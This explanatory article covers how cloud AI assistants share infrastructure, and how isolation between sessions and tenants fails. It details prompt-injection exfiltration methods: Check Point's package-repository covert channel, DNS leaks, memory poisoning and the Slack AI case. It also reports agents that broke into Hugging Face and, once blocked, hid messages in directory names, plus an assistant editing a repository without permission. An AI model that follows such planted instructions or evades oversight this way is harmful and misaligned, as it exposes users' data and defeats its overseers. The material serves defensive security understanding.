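# Security risks of shared multi-tenant infrastructure for AI assistants

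## What AI assistants share when they run in the cloud

A cloud AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model with a chat interface and a set of tools, all running on the provider's computers rather than the user's. Providers serve all their customers from one large installation, an arrangement called multi-tenancy, rather than building a separate copy for each. A tenant is a customer, either a person or an organisation, whose data the provider must keep separate from other customers' data. A session is one continuous run of the assistant for one user, with its conversation, files and permissions.

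Webmail and online accounting worked this way long before AI assistants did, but assistants add two complications. Many run code on the provider's servers, and that code comes from users or from a model acting on their requests. Assistants also read outside text, such as emails and web pages, and a model may follow instructions hidden there. The security problem is to stop data or instructions in one session from getting into another. Any mechanism meant to do this is an isolation boundary.

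### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of a small company has linked her work email to an assistant. She uploads a spreadsheet of monthly sales and asks for a chart. The spreadsheet is missing one month's figure, which is in an email. Her request passes through six parts of the provider's system. The table shows the usual arrangement, though providers differ in the details.

| Component | Its job here | Who uses the same component | Whose data it should handle for her |
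|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Receives the question and the file | Everyone | Her own |
| Conversation store | Saves and returns the messages | Everyone | Her own |
| Model server | Runs the language model | Everyone, though saved computation may stay within one organisation | This session's |
| Code interpreter | Draws the chart | One session, often on a machine that also runs other sessions | This session's |
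| Internal services | Supply software packages, file storage and login checks | Everyone | Depends on the service |
| Connector | Fetches the email | The software serves everyone; the permission belongs to one user | Her own |

The web front end consists of the page in the user's browser and the servers that receive what the user types. Those servers match the browser to the user's account and attach that identity to everything they pass on. Most of the later components rely on that identity being correct.

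Customers also share the database that stores their conversations. A language model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the provider has to fetch the earlier conversation and send it to the model again each time. According to Stanford CS145's *Case Study 1.2*, ChatGPT fetches conversations from PostgreSQL, an open-source database, using one primary copy that accepts new data and dozens of read-only copies that answer lookups. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Scaled to 800 Million Users With Postgres* describes that single primary as serving all 800 million users. With so many users sharing a database, a customer's privacy depends on each query selecting the right rows.

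*Per-Tenant Inference Isolation* (2026), a developer's blog post on tianpan.co, distinguishes between logical and physical separation of tenants' records. With logical separation, all tenants' records share one index, and every query includes a condition that restricts it to one tenant. With physical separation, each tenant has its own index. The post discusses vector databases, which search documents by similarity of meaning. A characteristic failure of logical separation in these databases occurs when a programmer forgets the condition on one query path, and the search returns the closest matches from any tenant's documents.

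The model server is a machine with graphics processors that runs the language model. Before the model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt, which includes the provider's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and any text from the spreadsheet. The server can store the intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them when a later prompt starts the same way. OpenAI states in its autumn 2026 documentation that it keeps these results on individual machines and does not share them between organisations, although all organisations use the same model.

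To draw the chart, the model writes a short Python program, which the code interpreter runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what the code can read, change or contact. Many sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts an extra kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. This extra kernel handles most of the container's requests itself, so code inside has little direct contact with the host. A virtual machine has its own full kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates it from its neighbours. A microVM is a virtual machine pared down to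 start quickly, and engineers generally consider its isolation stronger than a plain container's.

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, reconstructs how ChatGPT ran code and handled uploaded files in 2024. When a conversation needed to run code or accept a file, OpenAI's systems used Docker and Kubernetes to launch a container. A small web server inside the container received the user's file from OpenAI's back end, took in the Python code and sent back the results. The uploaded file went into a folder inside the container, and the environment reset when the session ended. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation describes a similar life cycle for the version it sells to developers. Any file in the model's input goes into the container automatically, later steps of the same conversation can reuse the container, and OpenAI discards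 its contents after 20 idle minutes.

That same documentation also calls the container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", although the two terms normally mean different things. Both could be accurate, since a provider can run containers inside virtual machines, but a customer cannot tell from the label how the provider isolates the code.

If the chart program needs a plotting library that the container lacks, it fetches the library from an internal service that stores software packages. Other internal services hold files or check credentials. All tenants typically share these services, which are easy to overlook because users never see them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported that Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, examined ChatGPT in 2026 and found that containers belonging to different accounts could not communicate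 with one another but could all reach the same internal service.

The last component is the connector, which lets the assistant use her email account with her permission. The model sends a request for the missing figure, the connector fetches the message, and the text of the email is added to the conversation. Organisations on Claude's business plans can set egress controls, which limit the outside destinations a sandbox can contact. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that connections made through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools to assistants) keep working whatever the egress setting. Data can therefore still leave through a connector after an administrator has switched off the sandbox's internet access.

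### Why providers share components

Part of the reason is cost. A chart takes seconds to draw, so a server reserved for one customer would stand idle for most of the day. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the developers' counterpart to the feature in the Claude app, a container has one processor and 5 GiB of memory, and costs five cents an hour once an organisation has used its monthly free allowance. Containers that small are economical only if one physical server runs many of them.

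Start-up time also matters, because the user is waiting. In the security guidance for its programming assistant, Claude Code, Anthropic describes the choice of isolation technology as a trade-off between security strength, performance and operational complexity. Providers also save time by keeping an environment alive and reusing it. Anthropic's developer service freezes a container after about five idle minutes and can restore it on request for up to 30 days. But a reused container still holds whatever earlier requests left in it.

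The largest savings come from reusing computation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a system that checks whether it has already processed the opening of a prompt and, if so, reuses the stored result. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, this cuts the wait before the first word of the answer by up to 80% and input cost by up to 90%. Under OpenAI's newer prices, storing the opening of a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input rate on most of its recent models, and each later use costs 0.1 times that rate. Ten requests with the same opening therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 units for that opening, compared with 10 units without a cache. A member of the Claude Code team, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), wrote that the team runs alerts on its rate of cache reuse and declares an incident when the rate falls too low.

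A provider that stopped reusing saved results to keep customers isolated would pay several times more for the same work. OpenAI does reuse them, but only within a single organisation.

### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse

Isolation can mean separating two sessions of one user, two users in one organisation, or two tenants. A product can enforce one of these separations strictly and deliberately relax another, so a claim that sessions are "isolated" is not very informative unless it specifies which separation is meant.

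Some sharing between one user's sessions is intentional. People want an assistant to remember their preferences, and files in a Claude project are available to every conversation in that project. Developers who use Anthropic's code execution service partly control the boundary between sessions. Each request gets a new container unless the developer supplies the identifier of an old one, so an application that supplies the same identifier for two unrelated conversations merges their files. A failure to separate one user's sessions exposes that person's data only to that person, but it can still do harm because instructions that an attacker planted in one conversation may survive into the next.

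Users in the same organisation do not necessarily have the right to read each other's messages. In August 2024, researchers found that Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, combined text from public and private channels in a single prompt when it answered a question. According to tianpan.co's *Multi-User AI Sessions* (2026), an attacker could post instructions in a public channel that Slack AI would take in while answering a colleague's question. Those instructions could then extract secrets, such as access keys, from the colleague's private messages. *Multi-User AI Sessions* attributes the flaw to Slack AI treating all the text in the prompt as a shared pool, without access control for each user. Slack patched the flaw after the researchers reported it.

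Developers who build their own multi-user assistants have to create this boundary themselves. GitHub's documentation for software built on its Copilot assistant includes sample code that puts the user's identifier in each session's name and refuses to resume a session for anyone else. It also describes sessions that several people share on purpose, for team chat or joint code review. A companion guide covers running one copy of Copilot for many users and tenants at once. Copilot's default access to operating-system tools would be reasonable on a personal computer but dangerous on a shared server, so the developer must turn it off in this case.

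Providers make their firmest promises about the boundary between tenants, which separates customers who have no relationship with each other. They enforce it in different ways. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a repost of an Amazon article, describes a service that runs each agent session in its own microVM. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* runs code in containers inside Oracle's own account rather than the customer's, so any protections the customer has built around its own Oracle account do not cover that code.

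A provider's tenant may also have tenants of its own. For example, a software company may serve a thousand client firms through a single OpenAI account. OpenAI treats the company as one organisation, so the rule against sharing caches across organisations does not separate the thousand clients from each other. OpenAI tells such developers that they can assign a separate cache key to each customer. One benefit is that this helps prevent cache-hit probing, in which someone submits guesses at another person's prompt and watches for signs that the system has seen the text before. The key is optional on current models, so the clients have this protection from each other only if the company assigns separate keys.

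### Attackers and accidents

A co-tenant attacker has an ordinary account on the same service. They can run code on the provider's hardware without exploiting a flaw, because the provider offers code execution as a feature. Claude includes it in every plan, even the free one. From inside a legitimate sandbox, the attacker can look for a kernel bug, an internal service with overly broad permissions, or a side channel, which is an unintended signal, such as response time, that reveals something about another party's data. The victim does not have to do anything or even be online.

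In a prompt injection attack, an outsider, who may have no account at all, plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the victim's assistant will later read, and the model follows them against the user's interest. Anthropic's help page describes two possible results: Claude could download and run untrusted code in the sandbox, or it could read sensitive material from a connected source and send it to an outside server. According to the same page, the damage is limited to what the conversation can already access through the user's prompt, projects and active connections. This attack does not breach the separation between tenants, because it runs in the victim's own session with the victim's own permissions.

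Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how one malicious prompt could make an ordinary ChatGPT conversation leak messages and uploaded files. The data left the victim's supposedly closed sandbox through an unnoticed path to the public internet, but the attack did not open another tenant's session. Park demonstrated an even narrower attack, in which a planted instruction could start a background program in the victim's container that replaced links in uploaded documents with links to phishing sites. The program ran only until the session ended, but by then the user might have sent the altered documents to colleagues. Park recommended that providers disable or restrict background processes.

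The two approaches are more dangerous together. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published by Check Point Research in September 2026, describes an attacker who has a ChatGPT account and also plants an instruction in the victim's session. The instruction could arrive in a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT. A single ordinary message from the victim was then enough to trigger the attack, as eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* explains. ChatGPT answered the message normally, but the planted instruction also made it fetch a hidden command from an internal package service, run it with access to the victim's data and leave the result on the service, where the attacker's own container could read it. The two containers never contacted each other directly. The package service served as a covert channel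 between the accounts, meaning a path that two parties deliberately use to exchange data through something not meant for communication.

Data can leak between users without an attacker. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users saw other people's conversation titles in their own history. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that programs use to access the Redis data store, and warned affected users that their payment information might also have been exposed. *OpenAI* (Paganini, 2023), an article on the incident, also lists chat titles and personal information among the exposed data. The leak involved no hostile code or hidden instructions, and a stronger sandbox would not have prevented it because the data never passed through one.

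### The container design in claude.ai

Providers rarely publish much about how they keep tenants apart. Willison has complained that it is hard to know how far to trust a sandboxing product without thorough documentation. In May 2026, he singled out Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. The post compares three products. Two, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, run on the user's own computer, where the main concern is what the AI might do to that computer. The third, claude.ai, is the web version and runs all code on Anthropic's infrastructure.

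Claude runs code for claude.ai users in a gVisor container on dedicated infrastructure. The container's files last for one session, and Claude cannot see the files on the user's computer. These restrictions limit both the damage the tool can do and its usefulness. Anthropic describes the threat model as a traditional one: it must protect its own infrastructure from hostile code and each tenant from the others. It also says on its help page that users never share a sandbox. Anthropic does not explain in either document whether different tenants' containers run on the same physical machine. If they do, a tenant who found a flaw in gVisor or the kernel could use it to attack the others.

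Most of the security work before launch went into network configuration, checks between internal services, and orchestration (the software that starts, assigns and removes containers). Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." Its reasoning is that gVisor and seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a program can make to the kernel, have withstood well-resourced attackers for years, while the code that joins them into a product is new and few outsiders have tested it.

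Anthropic's main evidence comes from Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. Anthropic's own proxy checked where outgoing traffic was going and allowed anything addressed to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the proxy allowed because the destination was approved. The virtual machine's isolation did not fail, and the attacker never entered any other customer's session. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

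This is one company's judgement of its own systems, and the incident happened in a different product from claude.ai. None of the failures in the post involved one claude.ai tenant reaching another. But the ChatGPT cases fit the same pattern. The 2023 leak came through a data-store library and the 2026 covert channel through a package service, and neither required breaking the container itself.

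## Files, memory and records that cross sessions

One session's data can leak into another even when the assistant's container works as designed and no one breaks out of a sandbox. This happens when two sessions use the same store, such as a folder, a database connection or a saved memory, and nothing checks whose data is in it. In the mildest cases the data reaches only another of the same person's sessions, and in the worst it reaches a stranger at another company.

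### Custom GPTs in one container

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and, optionally, reference files. Its author can keep it private or publish it for others. Until May 2024, all the custom GPTs a person used ran their code in the same container as that person's ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security blog, describes a test in which the tester uploaded a file to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, then asked for the container's hostname (the name that identifies a computer on its network) and a list of its files. The tester then opened a custom GPT with the code interpreter switched on and asked the same questions. The hostname was the same, and the list included the uploaded file. The custom GPT could read and overwrite the file.

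This flaw exposed files between a user's sessions but not between accounts, because each user had a separate container that all their GPTs shared. Many GPTs are written by strangers, however, so someone who uploaded a spreadsheet of personal finances to ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT gave that GPT full access to the spreadsheet. As soon as a private GPT ran any code, ChatGPT also copied that GPT's reference files into the shared container, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

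The test showed that the malicious GPT could read and overwrite files even though OpenAI blocked the sandbox's internet access. To steal a file, the GPT would have needed another way to send the contents out, such as an outside service that its author had connected to it.

The blog Embrace the Red reported the flaw to OpenAI in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer later questions about its status, and the blog published the details after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had made one visible change, leaving the code interpreter off by default in new GPTs. The blog had recommended a separate container for every GPT session. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024, about six months after the report. Until then, users had little control because containers reset after an unspecified idle time and a command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer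 worked.

OpenAI had known since at least 2023 that files could carry over between a user's sessions. That year, while the code interpreter was still in development, an outside tester saved a file in one conversation and found it in the next, which contradicted GPT-4's earlier output that sessions were isolated. An engineer who had helped build the feature replied that OpenAI gave each user one sandbox, so sessions open at the same time could share files on its disk. The engineer agreed that this was a little surprising but said it had no security impact, because neither the Python interpreter nor the model was supposed to be a security boundary and the sandbox held nothing private of OpenAI's. The engineer compared the user to someone renting a virtual machine from Amazon.

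That comparison works if the person renting the machine also decides what runs on it. The tester never saw two users on one machine, so the boundary between accounts seems to have held. But a GPT written by a stranger follows the stranger's instructions, and through the shared disk it could reach everything the user had recently uploaded. OpenAI had built a boundary between users, but none between GPTs that different people had written and one user ran in the same sandbox.

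The reply was also incomplete before custom GPTs existed, because a document containing a prompt injection, opened in one conversation, could have directed the model to files from another. A 2024 system-level study of ChatGPT also found that files could be read across sessions. OpenAI later judged the overlap to be a security problem, which contradicts the engineer's judgement.

### What a container keeps, and for how long

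Giving each session its own container doesn't protect the files inside it from code already running there. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* describes a program that a planted instruction could start in ChatGPT's container, which watched the upload folder for new Word and Excel files and altered them. OpenAI didn't restrict background programs in the sandbox, so a single successful injection affected every such file the user added for the rest of the session.

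Park notes that a session could last several hours. Nothing passed through the container into another session or account. Under the arrangement OpenAI ended in May 2024, the same program could presumably also have altered files from the user's other GPTs.

Park also lists tampering with the container's small web server as a risk. Ordinary sandbox code could not open the server's own folder, but Park says it could interfere with Python modules that the server loads from a shared part of the environment. The demonstration with the user's documents did not depend on this.

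The risk from leftover files depends on how long a container lasts and who can return to it. OpenAI's containers for developers expire after 20 minutes of inactivity, so a busy conversation can keep its files for much longer. Anthropic's can last up to 30 days, so a developer's application that mixes up two container identifiers could give one customer a file that another uploaded weeks earlier.

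The consumer version of Claude is stricter, because Anthropic keeps a container's files there for only one session. The evidence for Google comes from outside the company. In early 2024, Embrace the Red noted that Bard, since renamed Gemini, did not seem to share container files between chats, but this doesn't show how long Google keeps a container.

### How ChatGPT delivered replies to the wrong users

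Besides files, sessions can share running programs and open connections, which web services reuse. A mistake there can expose one customer's data to another. MITRE's *CWE-488*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this fault "exposure of data element to wrong session". Its example is a web page that greets visitors by name but keeps the name in a variable that all visitors share. The page works correctly with one visitor at a time, but if a second arrives before it has greeted the first, both see the second visitor's name.

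The ChatGPT leak of 20 March 2023 was a fault of this kind. ChatGPT's servers kept a pool of open connections to the Redis data store, because opening a new one for every lookup would have been slow. Replies on a connection came back in the order of the requests, with no label to show whose they were. The leak then happened as follows:

1. A server took a connection from the pool and asked Redis for a record belonging to user A.
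2. Something cancelled A's request after the question had gone out but before the server had read the reply.
3. The connection went back into the pool with A's reply still on its way.
4. The server picked the same connection for user B and asked for B's record.
5. It read the first reply waiting on the connection, which was A's, and treated it as B's.

If the leftover reply was the wrong type, B's request produced an error. If it was the type B's request expected, such as a list of conversation titles, ChatGPT showed it to B as B's own. Neither user had done anything unusual, and B could not choose whose data to receive.

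The most complete figures on the ChatGPT leak come from 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article about a later Claude outage. The leak exposed some billing information for about 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, billing addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards. Some users could also see conversation titles and the first message of another user's new conversation. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) reports that the leak lasted nine hours. According to the blog post, the application code was correct and the fault was in the connection pool, "two libraries down". A review of OpenAI's own code could therefore have missed it.

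The leak crossed accounts, and therefore tenants. To fix this kind of fault, the library has to discard a connection after a cancelled request, or at least read the leftover reply before anyone else can use the connection.

### When software doesn't check whose record it is

In the 2023 fault, the servers sent correct requests, but the replies got mixed up. In other cases, the software looks up a record without checking that it belongs to the person asking.

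Atlassian's *Tenant data isolation*, a guide for developers who build on the company's products, gives two examples of data crossing between tenants. In the first, a program stores the current user in a variable to avoid looking the user up again. If the hosting service keeps the program running and sends it a request from another company, the program returns the previous company's user. In the second, a program stores issues from Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, under their issue keys. Two companies can have issues with the same key, so one company's issue can replace the other's. Developers can avoid both errors by keeping no such data between requests or by including the tenant's identifier in every lookup.

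Asana, which makes project-management software, had a confirmed data exposure between customers in 2025. On 1 May it launched a server that let outside language models read and summarise its customers' work through the MCP standard. According to BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data*, the company discovered on 4 June that a flaw in the logic of its own server had exposed data to users at other organisations. The exposure lasted over a month, compared with nine hours at OpenAI. One likely reason is that ChatGPT users could see strangers' chat titles in their own sidebars, while an assistant that draws on another company's tasks may include them in a summary that looks ordinary.

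Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, had a simpler flaw. Its servers gave each prompt and its answer an identifying number, but didn't check that they belonged to the user requesting them. In December 2024, the security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found that changing the number in a request returned another user's prompt and answer. Meta fixed this in January 2025. Like OpenAI's flaw, it exposed data across accounts, but an attacker could have exploited it deliberately and repeatedly, whereas OpenAI's exposed data only by accident.

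A post on tianpan.co warns that a badly configured vector index shared by several tenants can return other tenants' documents before the tenant filter is applied. The user may never see these documents, but any logging software between the index and the filter will have recorded them. The post recommends hard isolation between tenants.

### The disputed reports of 2026

Unlike those cases, several reports from 2026 have no known cause. They are harder to judge because language models sometimes invent text unrelated to the user's request, and this text can look the same as another user's data.

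During a Claude outage in early June, several developers said on X that Anthropic's servers had sent them answers to other people's prompts. 新智元 describes a screenshot of Claude writing an article about sport in Colombia, which the user had not asked for. It also cites cside, a security company that said it had seen screenshots but would not publish them because they contained other customers' prompts and outputs. When 新智元 published its article, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a leak. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* says the incident report covered five models and a little over three hours, and described elevated errors without mentioning exposed data. The claim is worth investigating because overloaded systems cancel many requests, which makes an outage a plausible time for a repeat of the 2023 fault, but this doesn't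 confirm that a leak occurred.

In July, a report of context crossing between workspaces drew wide attention. It came from one customer with a Claude enterprise account, whose session suddenly turned to Minecraft. The customer wondered whether a colleague had been discussing the game in another session, though apparently no one asked the colleague, and later reported a similar incident in Claude's mobile app under the same account. The customer also found that a list of files in the original session included minecraft.py, part of a common programming library. That filename could have led the model to the subject without any leak. The report shows that Claude produced irrelevant text, twice by the customer's account, but doesn't establish where the text came from.

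In the public discussion that followed, an anonymous participant claimed to know of two cases in which intermediate servers had swapped customers' responses, one with Claude models and one with GPT models. In one case, a gateway mishandled a routine status message and fell one reply behind, so each caller received the answer to the previous caller's prompt. The same ordering failure occurred in March 2023. The participant named neither provider and supplied no documents, so the account shows how such a swap could occur but does little to establish that either swap did.

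*Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a better documented report from the same month, concerns Cursor, a programming assistant. A Linux user, canardleteer, was working in English on a Rust programming project when the assistant, without a new message, began looking for files from a Chinese-language web project on someone's Mac. It used a specific username and folder names, then wrote a design document for that project in Chinese. Cursor's staff replied that the model had invented all of it, but canardleteer objected that the details were too specific and consistent to be invented. Another user in the thread described seeing other people's prompts and said the assistant had changed a remote code repository without permission.

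The session record shows no web search, so the material did not come from a search result. None of the Mac folders existed on the user's computer, and every attempt to open them failed, so the assistant did not read another customer's files through its file tools. The folder names first appeared in requests that the model wrote. The model could have repeated them from its training data, invented them, or taken them from another customer's prompt that had entered this one by mistake. Their detail doesn't show which happened, because models can invent detailed names and can also repeat real ones from training. Cursor could find out by checking whether any customer had sent those folder names at about that time. Its staff opened a ticket after receiving the session record, but the public thread ends with the user still waiting for a result.

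Cursor's staff do accept that one user's chats can interfere with each other. Replying to yaakov_fg in *Content pollution between concurrent chats*, they said they were working on better isolation and suggested using separate windows in the meantime. The user answered that Cursor would not open the same project in two windows, and that extra windows used much more memory. *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage*, another user's report to Cursor, describes a session that correctly posted its review of a code change on GitHub, but then also posted a reply in a Slack thread that belonged to a different session of the same user. No other account's data was involved, but colleagues could read a message that nobody had meant to send.

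### Saved memory

A file left in a container has no effect until a program or a model opens it. In 2023, the outside tester found no file that the model read automatically at the start of a session, and none that survived a reset. By contrast, the provider keeps saved memory after the container is gone and adds it to the prompt of later sessions so that the assistant can recall a user's preferences and past work.

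An attacker can use a single prompt injection to affect a user's later sessions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden text instructing the model to save a new "preference", such as always recommending a certain supplier. If the model complies, the instruction is stored in the user's memory and remains there after the session ends and the provider deletes the session's files. When the user starts a new conversation, the system loads the memory before the first question, and the model treats the attacker's instruction as the user's own preference. This attack crosses sessions within one account, but a memory or project folder shared by several colleagues could also spread the instruction to them.

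Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and says it can also happen in other places, including the instruction files that Claude Code reads in a project folder and the saved state of agents that run on a schedule. It describes the risk as growing but reports no actual case of poisoned product memory. It has fixed a related flaw in Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer. A downloaded project could include a settings file containing a command, which Claude Code ran at start-up before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

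Models resist most injections when they first encounter them. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. But an attack on memory has to succeed only once to be present in every later session, until someone notices and deletes the entry.

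A malicious instruction may also be harder to recognise when it is stored than when it is new. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent the colleague's access keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on detecting departures from what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. A poisoned memory differs in that the user never typed it, but it can reach the model in much the same form. Anthropic expects providers will need to screen for malicious instructions when a session starts. Such a screen would work better if each memory entry recorded its source, so that a sentence copied from a web page was not mistaken for the user's own.

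## Internal services and network paths between isolated containers

Two customers' containers can still have a way to exchange data when the provider blocks every direct connection between them. For example, both may be able to connect to a server that stores software packages. If that server lets a container attach a note to a package, one container can write a note and the other can read it. A correctly working firewall between the containers doesn't prevent this, because each container connects only to a server it is allowed to use.

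Any shared service can become a path between isolated containers if one customer can change something in it that another customer can observe. Containers rely on shared services to install missing libraries and look up the addresses of permitted websites, so providers can't avoid the risk by removing these services altogether.

### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. Forbidding the program to send messages or write to the owner's files is not enough. The program could still lock and unlock a file that the owner's program also has permission to open. If the owner's program tries to open the file at regular intervals and records a 1 when it is locked and a 0 when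 it isn't, it receives the data one bit at a time, even though the file's contents never change.

Lampson introduced the term covert channel for paths that nobody intended for communication, such as one program's effect on the speed of another. In 1985, the US Department of Defense divided covert channels into storage channels and timing channels in its criteria for secure computer systems. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can look up, such as a file's lock, name or label. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures the delay.

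A package server can offer both a storage channel and a timing channel. A note attached to a package is a storage channel. Many package servers keep a copy of a package after the first request so that they can deliver it faster next time, and this can create a timing channel. The sender requests a rarely used package to signal a 1, or leaves it alone to signal a 0. The receiver then requests the same package and times the delivery. This method passes only one bit per package, whereas a note can carry a whole paragraph, and a request from an unrelated customer could corrupt the message. Storage channels are easier to find, because an administrator can list what each container may change and check who else can read it.

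Lampson's simplest rule, which he recognised as impractical, was that a confined program may not call any other program. A looser rule allowed calls to programs that were either trustworthy or themselves confined. For a cloud assistant, this means that isolating the containers is not enough if they can all call a package server that doesn't keep customers apart.

### The package repository behind ChatGPT

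ChatGPT's containers could not connect to the internet directly, but by January 2026 they could install Python and JavaScript packages. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, asked ChatGPT to examine its own container and work out how. ChatGPT's report showed that OpenAI had configured the packaging tools to fetch everything through an internal OpenAI address instead of from the public package sites. The container held a username and password for this address. The username was "reader", and the container's network setting included "packages only", so OpenAI apparently meant the containers to do nothing but download packages.

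The packages came from Artifactory, JFrog's package repository. Artifactory keeps copies of public packages and can also store properties, which are labels that describe an item, such as a note that a package has passed its tests. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that the credentials in ChatGPT's containers could be used to set and read properties on stored items as well as to download packages. If these were the "reader" credentials that Willison had seen, the account had wider permissions than its name implied.

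Containers from different accounts could reach the same stored items, so a container in one account could read a property set by a container in another. Check Point's researchers confirmed this by writing a property from a container in one account and reading it moments later from a container in a second account, TechRadar reports. When the data was too large for one property, they split it across several and reassembled it after reading it. The channel worked in both directions, so it could carry commands to a container as well as results from it.

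This was a storage channel between accounts, and therefore between tenants, and it didn't depend on a flaw in the container software or the kernel. Any container could read the properties that any other had written, so anyone else who knew where to look could in principle read data that an attacker moved this way.

### What the attacker still needed

The repository did not let an attacker look inside a victim's container, so using it as a covert channel required a sender inside the victim's session. The attacker used prompt injection to make the model fill that role by copying private email into the label of a software package. Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". The model has no malicious aim, but planted text causes it to misuse access that the user granted for legitimate reasons.

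The planted instruction told ChatGPT to check the repository for a command during its next ordinary reply. Because the command was in the repository, the attacker could decide later what to steal, and someone who inspected the planted text might not have learned what the target was.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and then asked for something unrelated to email. ChatGPT answered and, in the same turn, retrieved data from the mailbox and passed it to the attacker's session through the repository. The answer looked ordinary and contained nothing from the mailbox. The only clue was a small "Talked to Gmail" label. Divya points out that the label appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to refuse.

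ChatGPT has an "Always ask" setting that requires the user's approval before a connected app acts, and eSecurity Planet recommends stricter confirmation settings like this one. A request to open Gmail in the middle of an unrelated conversation might well have made the victim suspicious. But people get used to approving requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

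The attacker also needed a ChatGPT account, though probably not a paid one, since Willison found the package feature in a free account too. The victim had to open or paste something containing the planted instruction and then send a message. The model had to follow the instruction, and the session had to hold something worth stealing, which could include email, chat history, uploaded files and data from other connected apps.

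Check Point's attack moved data between two ChatGPT accounts through OpenAI's own systems, without needing the victim's password or a server outside OpenAI. A monitor that watched only traffic to the internet would have missed the transfer. An earlier attack, ShadowLeak, did need an outside server. The security company Radware demonstrated it in September 2025, using a malicious email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send information from the victim's Gmail account to a computer the attacker controlled.

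Check Point demonstrated the attack as a proof of concept, and neither Divya nor eSecurity Planet reports anyone using it against real customers. OpenAI had already retired the Artifactory instance by the time Check Point published its findings in September 2026, and the channel no longer worked. OpenAI's confirmation covered only that instance, and Check Point warned that other companies' assistants might have the same design.

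The repository may nevertheless have played a part in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in, and that both cases originated in the same shared internal service. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI stopped the agents from posting messages to one another, they created directories whose names served as messages, which is another storage channel. Neither article describes the agents taking data from a ChatGPT customer.

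### Name lookups from a closed container

In March 2026, Check Point had published a different way of getting data out of ChatGPT's containers, which used the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS converts a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that handles lookups for the domain's owner. The owner can read the whole name, including any part in front of the domain. A program can therefore send the owner data by encoding it in that part, without connecting to the owner's server itself.

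OpenAI blocked ordinary outbound connections from the containers but left DNS lookups working. Check Point Research used the lookups to carry data out and the replies to carry commands back in. Once a malicious prompt had started the leak, every later message in the conversation could leak more data. An attacker could offer the prompt online as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. The promise of paid features would also give users a reason to accept a long block of strange text.

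A DNS name can hold at most 253 characters, so sending a long contract this way would take hundreds of lookups. But the attacker could have the model extract or summarise the valuable parts first. Check Point demonstrated this with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, and described some symptoms. The GPT gave its assessment as usual, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

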